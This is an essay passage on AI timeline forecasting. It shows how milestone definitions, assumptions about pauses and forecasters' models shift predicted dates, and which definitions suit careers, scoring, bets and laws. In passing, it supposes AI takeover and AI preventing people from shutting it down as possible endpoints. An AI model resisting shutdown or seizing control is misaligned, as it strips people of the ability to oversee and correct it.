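A calculation in the August update also shows that some changes of definition matter little to the predicted date. "Coding uplift" is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters track the amount above 1 and assume it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would correspond to the Automated Coder.

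The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

*doublings needed* = log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25

At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The group's full model sets the threshold at 32 in the median case. The amount above 1 would then have to reach 31, which takes just under five doublings and moves the date to September 2028. Raising the threshold by more than half delays the milestone by only about four months.

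The estimate of the starting uplift matters much more for this milestone, moving the predicted date by two years, compared with four months for the definition. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in an earlier study, though it thought the figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true uplift in August was 1.04, the amount above 1 has to grow from 0.04 to 19. That takes almost nine doublings and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2030.

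This holds only for thresholds on the same fast-growing curve. If AI ability is growing exponentially, whether AGI means 90 or 99 percent of tasks might matter less than people suppose, unless the last tasks are very different. A threshold for what happens in the world is different from one for what AI can do, because its date also depends on laws, factories and customers. That is why Alexander's median gap is 4 years for AI that beats the geniuses but 10 for AI that does half of knowledge work.

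The same jump separates the AI Futures milestones from the point of no return. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz lists six events that a timeline might count down to:

- the development of an AI system with particular abilities
- some effect on the physical world
- the point of no return
- AI taking over AI research
- a visible takeover
- everyone's death

He gave fully automated AI research slightly less than even odds for 2027. He considered it unlikely, but a realistic possibility, that humanity would pass the point of no return or lose control of its future that year. His odds for the same year, based on the same evidence, therefore differed greatly depending on the milestone.

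Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. One reader asked what "no longer in control" meant, and suggested it might mean AI preventing people from shutting it down. An OpenAI employee replied that some people used such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction, and others for something like a gradual loss of power. Extinction could come decades after a loss of control, so even someone warning of a deadline months away needs to state which event they mean.

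### Two older examples

The largest gap between two definitions comes from surveys of AI researchers, and it is probably the least informative. In the 2017 survey described earlier, the median dates were about 2061 for every *task* and 2138 for every *occupation*. A forum post linked to *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* gives newer dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, from a survey conducted after the release of GPT-4.

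Both dates moved earlier, by 14 and 22 years, and the gap between them shrank from 77 years to 69. But the two questions describe nearly the same event, so most of the gap must come from the wording. Someone who reads "all occupations" may picture judges, priests and nursery teachers, and imagine each of them refusing to give up their job. A long gap between two forecasts is therefore poor evidence that the events themselves are far apart.

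Kokotajlo gave a cleaner example by converting one forecast into another without asking anyone a new question. The economist David Roodman had fitted a mathematical model to the history of world output. On the model's median path, output becomes infinite in 2047. That date can serve as a rough marker for explosive growth, though nobody expects output to become infinite.

In *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, Kokotajlo asked when the same path would imply transformative AI ("TAI"). He used Cotra's definition, which counts software as transformative if using it wherever profitable would more than double the economy within four years of its arrival. Kokotajlo measured Roodman's graph with a ruler and found that output doubles between about 2037 and 2040 on the median path, so he dated transformative AI to about 2037. This definition moved the predicted date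 ten years earlier without changing the expected future.

The conversion also applies to other paths. Output is close to infinite by 2040 in about a fifth of the model's simulated futures, and Kokotajlo took this to imply roughly a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030.

He warned readers not to take these dates literally. World growth has been slower than the model predicted for several decades, and the predicted singularity moves later each time the model is given newer data. He thought the median should be significantly later than 2037 and the distribution wider. For planning, he still preferred the point of no return, which he thought could come several years before or after transformative AI in this sense.

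### Dates that move while the milestone stays the same

Predicted dates often change for reasons unrelated to the definition, most simply because forecasters learn things. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and in August it moved again, to November 2027. Lifland's median went from early 2032 to the middle of 2030 and then to January 2030. Both medians moved about two years earlier in well under a year, while the milestone stayed the same.

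Forecasts can also move later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. Companies had trained new models to reason about mathematics and code, and people had hoped this skill would carry over to messier work, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly didn't. Over two-thirds of the models' improvement also seemed to come from giving them longer to think, which costs money every time someone asks a question.

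Two articles can give different dates, such as 2031 and 2033, without using different definitions. But the wording of the Metaculus question can still affect the date, because someone must devise, test and *publicly announce* such a system. If a company built one in 2029 and kept it secret until 2032, the answer would be 2032.

**Mode and median.** Press coverage of *AI 2027* combined several of these problems. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* described the scenario as a prediction that 2027 was the most likely year for AI to automate coding, with superintelligence following later that year. It then reported a delay of about three years, even though the new date it gave for superintelligence, 2034, is seven years after 2027.

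Kokotajlo's own median had moved much less, by about two years. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the scenario in April 2025, explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion but that his median was already 2028. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80 percent of the possibilities. When the Independent wrote its article, Kokotajlo's prediction was "around 2030".

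The newspapers may also have switched forecasters without realising it. The AI Futures Project's website used to show results based on Lifland's assumptions by default, and Lifland expected slower progress than Kokotajlo. The group later made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default to reduce the confusion.

Two forecasters can agree on the milestone and still be answering different questions if only one of them assumes that governments won't slow AI development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the AI Futures forecasters had not been clear about whether their dates were for what would actually happen or for what would happen if AI developed as fast as was technically feasible. Their written material implied the first, but some of them had been assuming the second. They have now settled on the second.

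Alexander's dates also assume no international pause and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Yet he gives a 40 percent chance of such a pause before the point of no return. Suppose a pause adds 20 years, the low end of his estimate, to each of the nine totals above in 40 percent of cases, and nothing changes in the other 60 percent. The median for the point of no return then moves from 2048 to 2057.

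That one unstated assumption changes the date by nine years, nearly as much as the difference between AGI and the point of no return. This calculation is too simple, because Alexander thinks that pauses are more likely if AI develops slowly, and that people might not need all the extra time. But someone planning to retire in 2050 would want the forecast that includes the pause, while a diplomat deciding whether to negotiate one would want the forecast without it.

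### One milestone, three dates

The 2023 dialogue in *AI Timelines* shows that forecasters can disagree widely even when they share a definition. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI would be able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063.

Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo usually preferred to forecast a weaker milestone than she did because they had different views about how society would react to AI. She thought that answering the same question mostly removed that difference. The remaining gap between their predicted dates came from disagreements about the technology itself.

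Kokotajlo and Cotra used similar models. Each estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and then asked when companies would be able to afford it. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation was lower by a factor of hundreds or thousands, partly because they disagreed about how AI would learn tasks with slow feedback. Someone balancing a broom finds out within a second whether a movement worked, while someone running a company may wait months. If AI has to learn slow tasks mainly by doing them, training it will take an enormous amount of computation. Kokotajlo expected that a lot of practice on quick tasks, followed by a little on slow ones, would be enough.

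Cotra had come to agree with much of this by 2023, but she still thought that models learned poorly from new information in the middle of a task and were too easy to trip up. She also thought the useful AI products of 2023 were about what she had naively expected for 2021, and she took this as a sign that making things work in practice is slow and painful. Kokotajlo accepted that he had underestimated those delays, but he thought they would add a few years at most, since a company can use AI for its own research without turning it into a public product.

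They also disagreed about when the easy growth would end. In 2023 a company could scale up quickly by spending more on chips already available. After a few years, further growth would require the whole chip industry to expand, which takes longer. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably reach the milestone before the easy growth ran out. Cotra thought it would more likely come afterwards, which spread her forecast over many more years.

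Erdil's 40-year forecast came from uncertainty about the kind of model Cotra and Kokotajlo used. Erdil gave a 50 percent chance that such a model captured most of what mattered. If Erdil had been sure that it did, the forecast would have been close to Cotra's. If the model was importantly wrong, Erdil saw no other clear route to such AI and expected a much longer wait.

This can turn 13 years into 40. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Cotra's view gives an 80 percent chance of reaching the milestone within 40 years, and the view that the model is wrong gives 20 percent. Someone who weights the two views equally gets 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 percent, so their median is 40 years. Erdil could have accepted every detail of Cotra's reasoning and still named a date 27 years later because he trusted that kind of reasoning less.

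The three did agree on some evidence that would change their minds. All of them would have expected the milestone substantially sooner if an AI trained on one type of video game could quickly learn to play a completely different type. They found this common ground only because they had first agreed on the question and could see that they still disagreed about the answer.

Later evidence has brought Erdil's and Kokotajlo's dates closer together. By April 2025, Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, or around 2045 (Erdil 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*). That is roughly 18 years earlier than his 2023 answer, for a slightly stricter milestone. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The two milestones don't match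 exactly, but the gap between the two men's dates had shrunk from 36 years to about 12.

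## Which definition serves which purpose

Whether those 12 years matter depends on how someone will use the date. A student choosing a course needs to know when effort will stop being worthwhile, even if nobody can see it happen. To rank forecasters, a website needs an event that everyone can see, whether or not it changes anyone's life. People making bets or drafting laws have other requirements, and neither the point of no return nor the recognition point meets them all.

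### Careers and grants

Suppose a student could start a five-year training course in January 2027. Suppose also that useful influence over AI will end in January 2035, but respected observers will keep relying on the past until January 2045. If the student treats the recognition point as the deadline, the course takes 5 of the 18 years available and is worthwhile if it makes the student at least 1.4 times as effective. If the deadline is the point of no return, the course takes 5 of 8 years and must make the student at least 2.7 times as effective. A course that doubled the student's effectiveness would therefore look excellent to a student planning around 2045, but taking it would be a mistake because only three years would remain to use the training.

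The recognition point can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose observers stop relying on the past in January 2032 but people keep their influence until 2050. A student who took 2032 as the deadline would turn the course down, thinking it left no time to use the training, when it would actually leave 18 years. The loss of influence is the better deadline for career decisions.

But influence may not end on one date, and some years matter more than others. tlevin therefore proposes that AI timelines should normally be about when people will make the most important decisions. Forecasters would describe how those decisions are spread over several periods instead of naming one deadline. People have probably made some of them already. Others will come just before or after someone builds AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives that, it will still have to decide what to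 use AI for.

tlevin's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. It makes the graduate 40 percent more effective each year until the end of 2036, when the rest of the person's CV starts to matter more. Someone who plans around a single median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, gets an exact tie, since seven years of work without the degree are worth the same as five years at 1.4 times the rate.

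To estimate how decisions are spread over time, tlevin uses rough numbers from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt forecast about even odds of fully automated AI research by March 2031, but put 60 percent of the importance after 2032. tlevin then adjusts for leverage, or how much difference one person's work makes. Leverage is probably higher if AI comes soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be once world leaders take it up. The work is also easier to aim if AI comes soon, because the companies, techniques and politicians involved will probably be the current ones.

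| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share × leverage | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13 | 13% |

Without the leverage column, getting the degree scores slightly higher. Someone who starts work at once is present for 60 points of importance up to 2036. The graduate is present for only 45 but is 1.4 times as effective, which makes 63. With leverage included, the graduate still scores 63, but the person who starts at once scores 90.

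tlevin says the leverage figures are quite possibly "totally wrong", since they come from a survey that asked a slightly different question. The conclusion doesn't need them to be accurate, though. Starting at once wins if leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times what it is in the next eight years, so the figure of 3 could be far too high without changing the answer. The calculation also credits people only with influence over decisions made while they are working. That suits an official who has to be in the room, but a research paper written in 2027 might shape a decision in 2034, which would strengthen the case for starting early.

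With the same numbers, the five-year course would have to make the student about 1.5 times as effective if only importance counts, and about 2.6 times if leverage also counts (assuming the benefit lasts beyond 2036). Few courses have that large a benefit, but some long projects might. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord adds that even a 50 percent loss hardly matters if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative.

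Ord's examples include Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Ord co-founded it in 2009, and it now has more than 10,000 members. Another is AI governance, a field that one researcher was trying to found ten years ago and that now employs hundreds of people. Ord picked these examples after they had succeeded, and most new organisations never get that far. But tlevin and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because a 40 percent improvement isn't worth missing two important years, while a tenfold improvement would be worth missing five.

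The recognition point still matters to a planner because it affects how much influence a given amount of money has. In a field that spends $100 million a year, a $10 million grant is a tenth of the total. If governments become alarmed and annual spending rises to $10 billion, the same grant is a thousandth. A funder who expects that to happen in 2030 has a reason to spend before then, even if the point of no return is decades away.

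### Forecasts that someone has to score

Forecasters measure their accuracy by comparing their probabilities with what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Calculating the score requires someone to determine whether the event happened.

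On 18 January 2022, in a comment on Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would bring the point of no return within five years at "something like 20%". The forecast will get a good score of 0.04 if the point hasn't passed by 18 January 2027, and a bad score of 0.64 if it has.

It isn't clear who could decide whether the point of no return has passed. That March, Karnofsky replied that society's ability to recognise and handle a difficult new problem has probably risen and fallen throughout history, and might already be so far below its peak that someone could claim the point had passed. Kokotajlo admitted in April that he didn't yet have good measures to forecast. He also called the point "a relative notion" and wrote that for people in 2010 it might have been the founding of OpenAI, while for people in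 2022 it was still years away.

As of December 2026, the point of no return, measured from 2022, probably hasn't passed. Limits on AI have become a subject of national politics, which suggests that people worried about AI have gained influence since 2022. Kokotajlo spent part of November debating what civilisation should plan to do, and he would have had little reason to if he thought it was too late. But some ways of losing influence would leave the world looking much as it does now. If half of them would, someone who initially saw a 20 percent chance that the point would have passed by now should still see an 11 percent chance (0.10 ÷ 0.90) after observing an ordinary-looking world. If all of them would, the chance would still be 20 percent after five years of observation.

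Kokotajlo had a better test in mind, because it could be checked against events people had seen. He had written a short story about how he expected the next five years to go, and said he would move towards longer timelines if progress turned out slower and less impressive than in the story. He thought the world would most likely match the story's ending without having passed the point of no return. In that case he would become more confident that the point would come between 2026 and 2036, even though the outcome he had given a 20 percent chance had not happened.

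Recognition is easier to score, because someone can ask the observers. The prediction-market question *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* had only one observer. It was to be settled by Kokotajlo's public statements on whether that year's leading language models had made him expect AGI later. Its rules covered what would happen if he said nothing, or if he moved his date because of a war in Taiwan rather than disappointing models. The question would be void if he contradicted himself. A panel of experts needs the same kind of rules, and under the repaired definition its organisers would also have to wait five years to confirm the result.

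Most forecasting contests avoid these problems by asking about something more concrete, such as when AI will be able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Ord told a commenter who wanted milestones like this that something "measurable and uncontroversial" isn't necessarily the best thing to forecast. Ord cares about the deadline for influencing AI, which the last 1 percent of remote jobs might not affect.

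Ord is right about what planners need, but a forecaster who predicts only when useful influence will end may never learn whether the forecasts are any good. Forecasters can address this by also predicting when AI will reach a given capability and showing how the two forecasts connect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that AI will be able to do 99 percent of remote jobs by 2032. The forecaster also gives a 60 percent chance that useful influence will have ended by then if AI has reached that level, and a 10 percent chance if it hasn't. The chance of having lost influence by 2032 is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30 percent. The capability forecast can be scored even if nobody can ever score the forecast about influence.

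### Bets

A bet needs public criteria too, and a prize the winner can use. In November 2020 Kokotajlo asked other forum users how he could bet on his estimate of a 50% chance of a point of no return by 2030. He explained that money was valuable to him only before that point, so a bet that paid out afterwards would be worth roughly nothing to him, whatever the odds.

Suppose he stakes $1,000 against a sceptic's $10,000. If he wins, the $10,000 arrives when it can no longer buy anything he cares about. If he loses, he pays $1,000 while he could still put it to good use. If both outcomes are equally likely, the bet costs him $500 on average, and raising the prize to a million dollars wouldn't make the bet any better for him.

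The sceptic could instead pay first and get back a larger sum if the point of no return hasn't passed by an agreed date. Someone suggested that Kokotajlo take $100 immediately and return $1,000 in 2035. He answered that an ordinary low-interest loan was strictly better, because he would pay back only about $130. A borrower who expects money to become useless before the loan is due is already making this kind of bet, at the bank's interest rate.

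Not everyone can borrow so cheaply. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* concerns a bet on human extinction by the end of 2027. One participant in the discussion could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10 percent interest and with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15 percent. A sceptic who pays first also wants some assurance of repayment. If the agreed repayment is double the original sum, the pessimist may have to lock away at least that much as security. One commenter pointed out that a pessimist with that much money would do better to donate some of it immediately to the campaign for an AI pause.

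Kokotajlo had enough money, but he wanted knowledge and help. He suggested a trade in which people who shared his goals but had longer timelines would act for five years as if he were right, and then he would act as if they were right. It would be hard to check whether either side was keeping its promise.

Later that month, in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), he offered to pay someone immediately in return for a public admission that he had been right, plus a platform, if that person later moved significantly towards his view. This bet is settled when one named observer moves towards his view, rather than at the point of no return, so it is a small bet on recognition. The admission would still be useless to him if it came too late for anyone to act on it.

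Financial markets offer a larger bet of the same kind. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected advanced AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when they wrote, so either such AI was probably further off or the markets were badly wrong.

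An investor who thinks the markets are wrong about AI can bet that interest rates will rise. The bet pays off when other traders change their minds, which requires far fewer people than the recognition point does. If that happens in 2029 and people lose control of AI in 2032, the investor has three years to spend the winnings. If it doesn't happen until 2033, the winnings come too late to be useful, even though the investor was right about AI.

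Buying shares in a chipmaker has a similar limitation. *Betting on AI risk* discusses people who say they acted on their fears about AI by buying Nvidia shares, and objects that they bet only on AI becoming big, not on it being "deadly". Their profits are evidence that they understood demand for chips. Someone who wants to bet on the danger has to find an earlier event whose outcome depends on whether the danger is real, and persuade a sceptic to bet on it.

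### Laws and treaties

A parliament that isn't ready to restrict the most powerful AI systems in 2027 might still want restrictions to begin automatically if the danger grows. The law could have them begin when experts agree that AI has made the past a poor guide. Officials could check this with a questionnaire, but by the time the experts agreed, the government might have lost the power to enforce anything. The law could instead have restrictions begin two years before the point of no return. That would be the right time, but no regulator could tell when it had come, and every affected company would deny that it had.

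Ord thinks governments can't solve this by waiting until the experts are surer, because the uncertainty probably won't clear up until the events arrive, when only "the most knee-jerk responses" would be left. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares a minister to the authorities of a town near a volcano. Some experts say it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks that could divert the lava if the eruption comes later. A government can likewise write emergency plans and train inspectors without waiting for a trigger or settling on a date.

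Restrictions need a trigger that an official can measure. Ord favours a moratorium on building superintelligence, and suggests it could limit what systems can do, how much they improve each year, or how much computing power companies use to have AI do AI research. Ord hasn't chosen between these limits, and accepts that developers might crowd just below whichever one governments set, ready to race if it were lifted. None of these limits is the point of no return, so lawmakers would have to guess how far before it each one falls and leave a margin.

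The margin may need to be large. If a law had begun to apply when Claude led 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development, regulators would have had about six months before that share passed 26 percent. A new agency could easily spend that long hiring its staff.

Campaigners and ministers also need to know when a restriction could pass, and a forecast of recognition is more useful for this. A participant in the discussion of *Enough about AI timelines* raised the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would do the most good. Holly Elmore, who wrote the post and leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thought trying to time this was too clever, because people are more likely to demand a pause after a disaster if they have already heard that a pause could prevent one.

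Another participant quoted a finding that American presidents gain influence, rather than use it up, when they get laws through Congress. This only partly supports Elmore, because it concerns presidents who won. A campaign that asks for a pause in 2027 and loses might gain supporters or might just look weak. But Shulman's advice to save effort for the decisive moment, unlike Elmore's advice, requires a fairly good forecast of when that moment will come.

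### When a finer date changes nothing

Elmore's main complaint in the April 2025 post was that people spend far too much time on timelines. Elmore argued that they already knew the risk was too high and too close, and that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. Elmore described people who dropped projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spent months looking for faster ones that were usually worse. They acted as though work counted only if they finished it before the median date, forgetting that a project can do good along the way and that AI may well arrive after the median. David Manheim added that if 90 percent unemployment or an existential risk is coming, the laws needed are the same whether it is five years away or seven.

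Suppose a five-year project is worthless if AI arrives first. If the chance of that rises from 20 to 25 percent, the project's expected value falls from 80 to 75 percent of its full value, a loss of about 6 percent. A quicker alternative that was safe from AI would overtake the project only if it was already within about 6 percent of the project's value. Ord observes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so most such changes shouldn't alter anyone's plans.

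Advice tied to a single date can also become outdated quickly. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024) collects advice for people who expected AGI in 2027, but by February 2026 Nikola had moved the median estimate to the end of 2029. A reader who rejected a four-year project in December 2024 because it would finish too late could have finished it a year before the new date.

But tlevin answered Elmore with a list of decisions that depend on timing. Campaigners need a different political strategy depending on whether the current American administration or its successor will make the important choices. Philanthropists' reasons for saving their money weaken if those choices are only a few years off. Safety research on today's models is worth more if the most dangerous models will work similarly. Another commenter pointed out that even a campaign for a pause has to decide how fast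 to spend its money and whether to expect a frightening accident before society loses its influence.

These questions depend on which of a few broad periods the decisions will fall in, and a change of a few months rarely affects that. Mowshowitz takes this middle position in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* (2025). He agrees with Greenblatt that precise dates for AGI matter little to what people should do, but that a big jump in the chance of upheaval within a few years can matter a lot. If the chance that AI arrives before the five-year project is finished rises from 20 to 60 percent, the project loses half its value, and many alternatives would then be better.

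By that standard, the choice of milestone deserves more attention than it gets. On Alexander's numbers, the median for the point of no return is 10 to 14 years later than the median for AGI. Someone could reject a project that would finish in 2036 because that is two years after the AGI median. Reading new AGI forecasts wouldn't correct this mistake, because the event that would make the project useless is the point of no return, and its median is about a decade after 2036.

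### How to state a timeline

A usable timeline needs four pieces of information: the milestone, whose influence or judgement counts, the statistic, and how someone would check it. The table gives these for three invented forecasts.

| | A research group's career planning | A forecasting contest | A campaign planning around expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Milestone** | The group has lost 80 percent of the influence over AI it had on 1 January 2027, and doesn't regain it | AI can do 99 percent of the fully remote jobs that existed on 1 January 2027 | 90 percent of a panel have stopped relying on pre-AI patterns, and this lasts five years |
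| **Whose influence or judgement counts** | The group's 12 members, acting together | Three judges, named in advance | 50 economists and engineers, named in advance |
| **Statistic** | 25% by 2031, 50% by 2037, 75% by 2055, if there is no international pause | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033, 75% by 2042, counting possible pauses | 25% by 2034, 50% by 2043, 75% by 2060, counting possible pauses |
| **How to check it** | Nobody can directly. Each January the members estimate what their work could still change, and score their forecasts of three earlier events | The judges test the best available systems each year and publish a ruling | The panel answers the same anonymous questionnaire every year |

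The research group's entry on checking is unsatisfying, but leaving it out would hide the difficulty. The group should also say whether its 50 percent includes cases where its influence ends because the problem has been solved, since those are no reason to hurry. The contest rules have to specify what happens if a company keeps its best system secret from the judges.

In conversation, a sentence or two is enough. Ines, who said that AI was three years away, could say, "I think it's as likely as not that by the end of 2029 some company will have built a system that can do any job done from a computer, and I'd trust an outside tester with access to check." Tom, who said fifteen, could say, "I think it's as likely as not that by the end of 2041 all five economists on my list will have stopped extrapolating from the twentieth century, and I'd find out by asking them."
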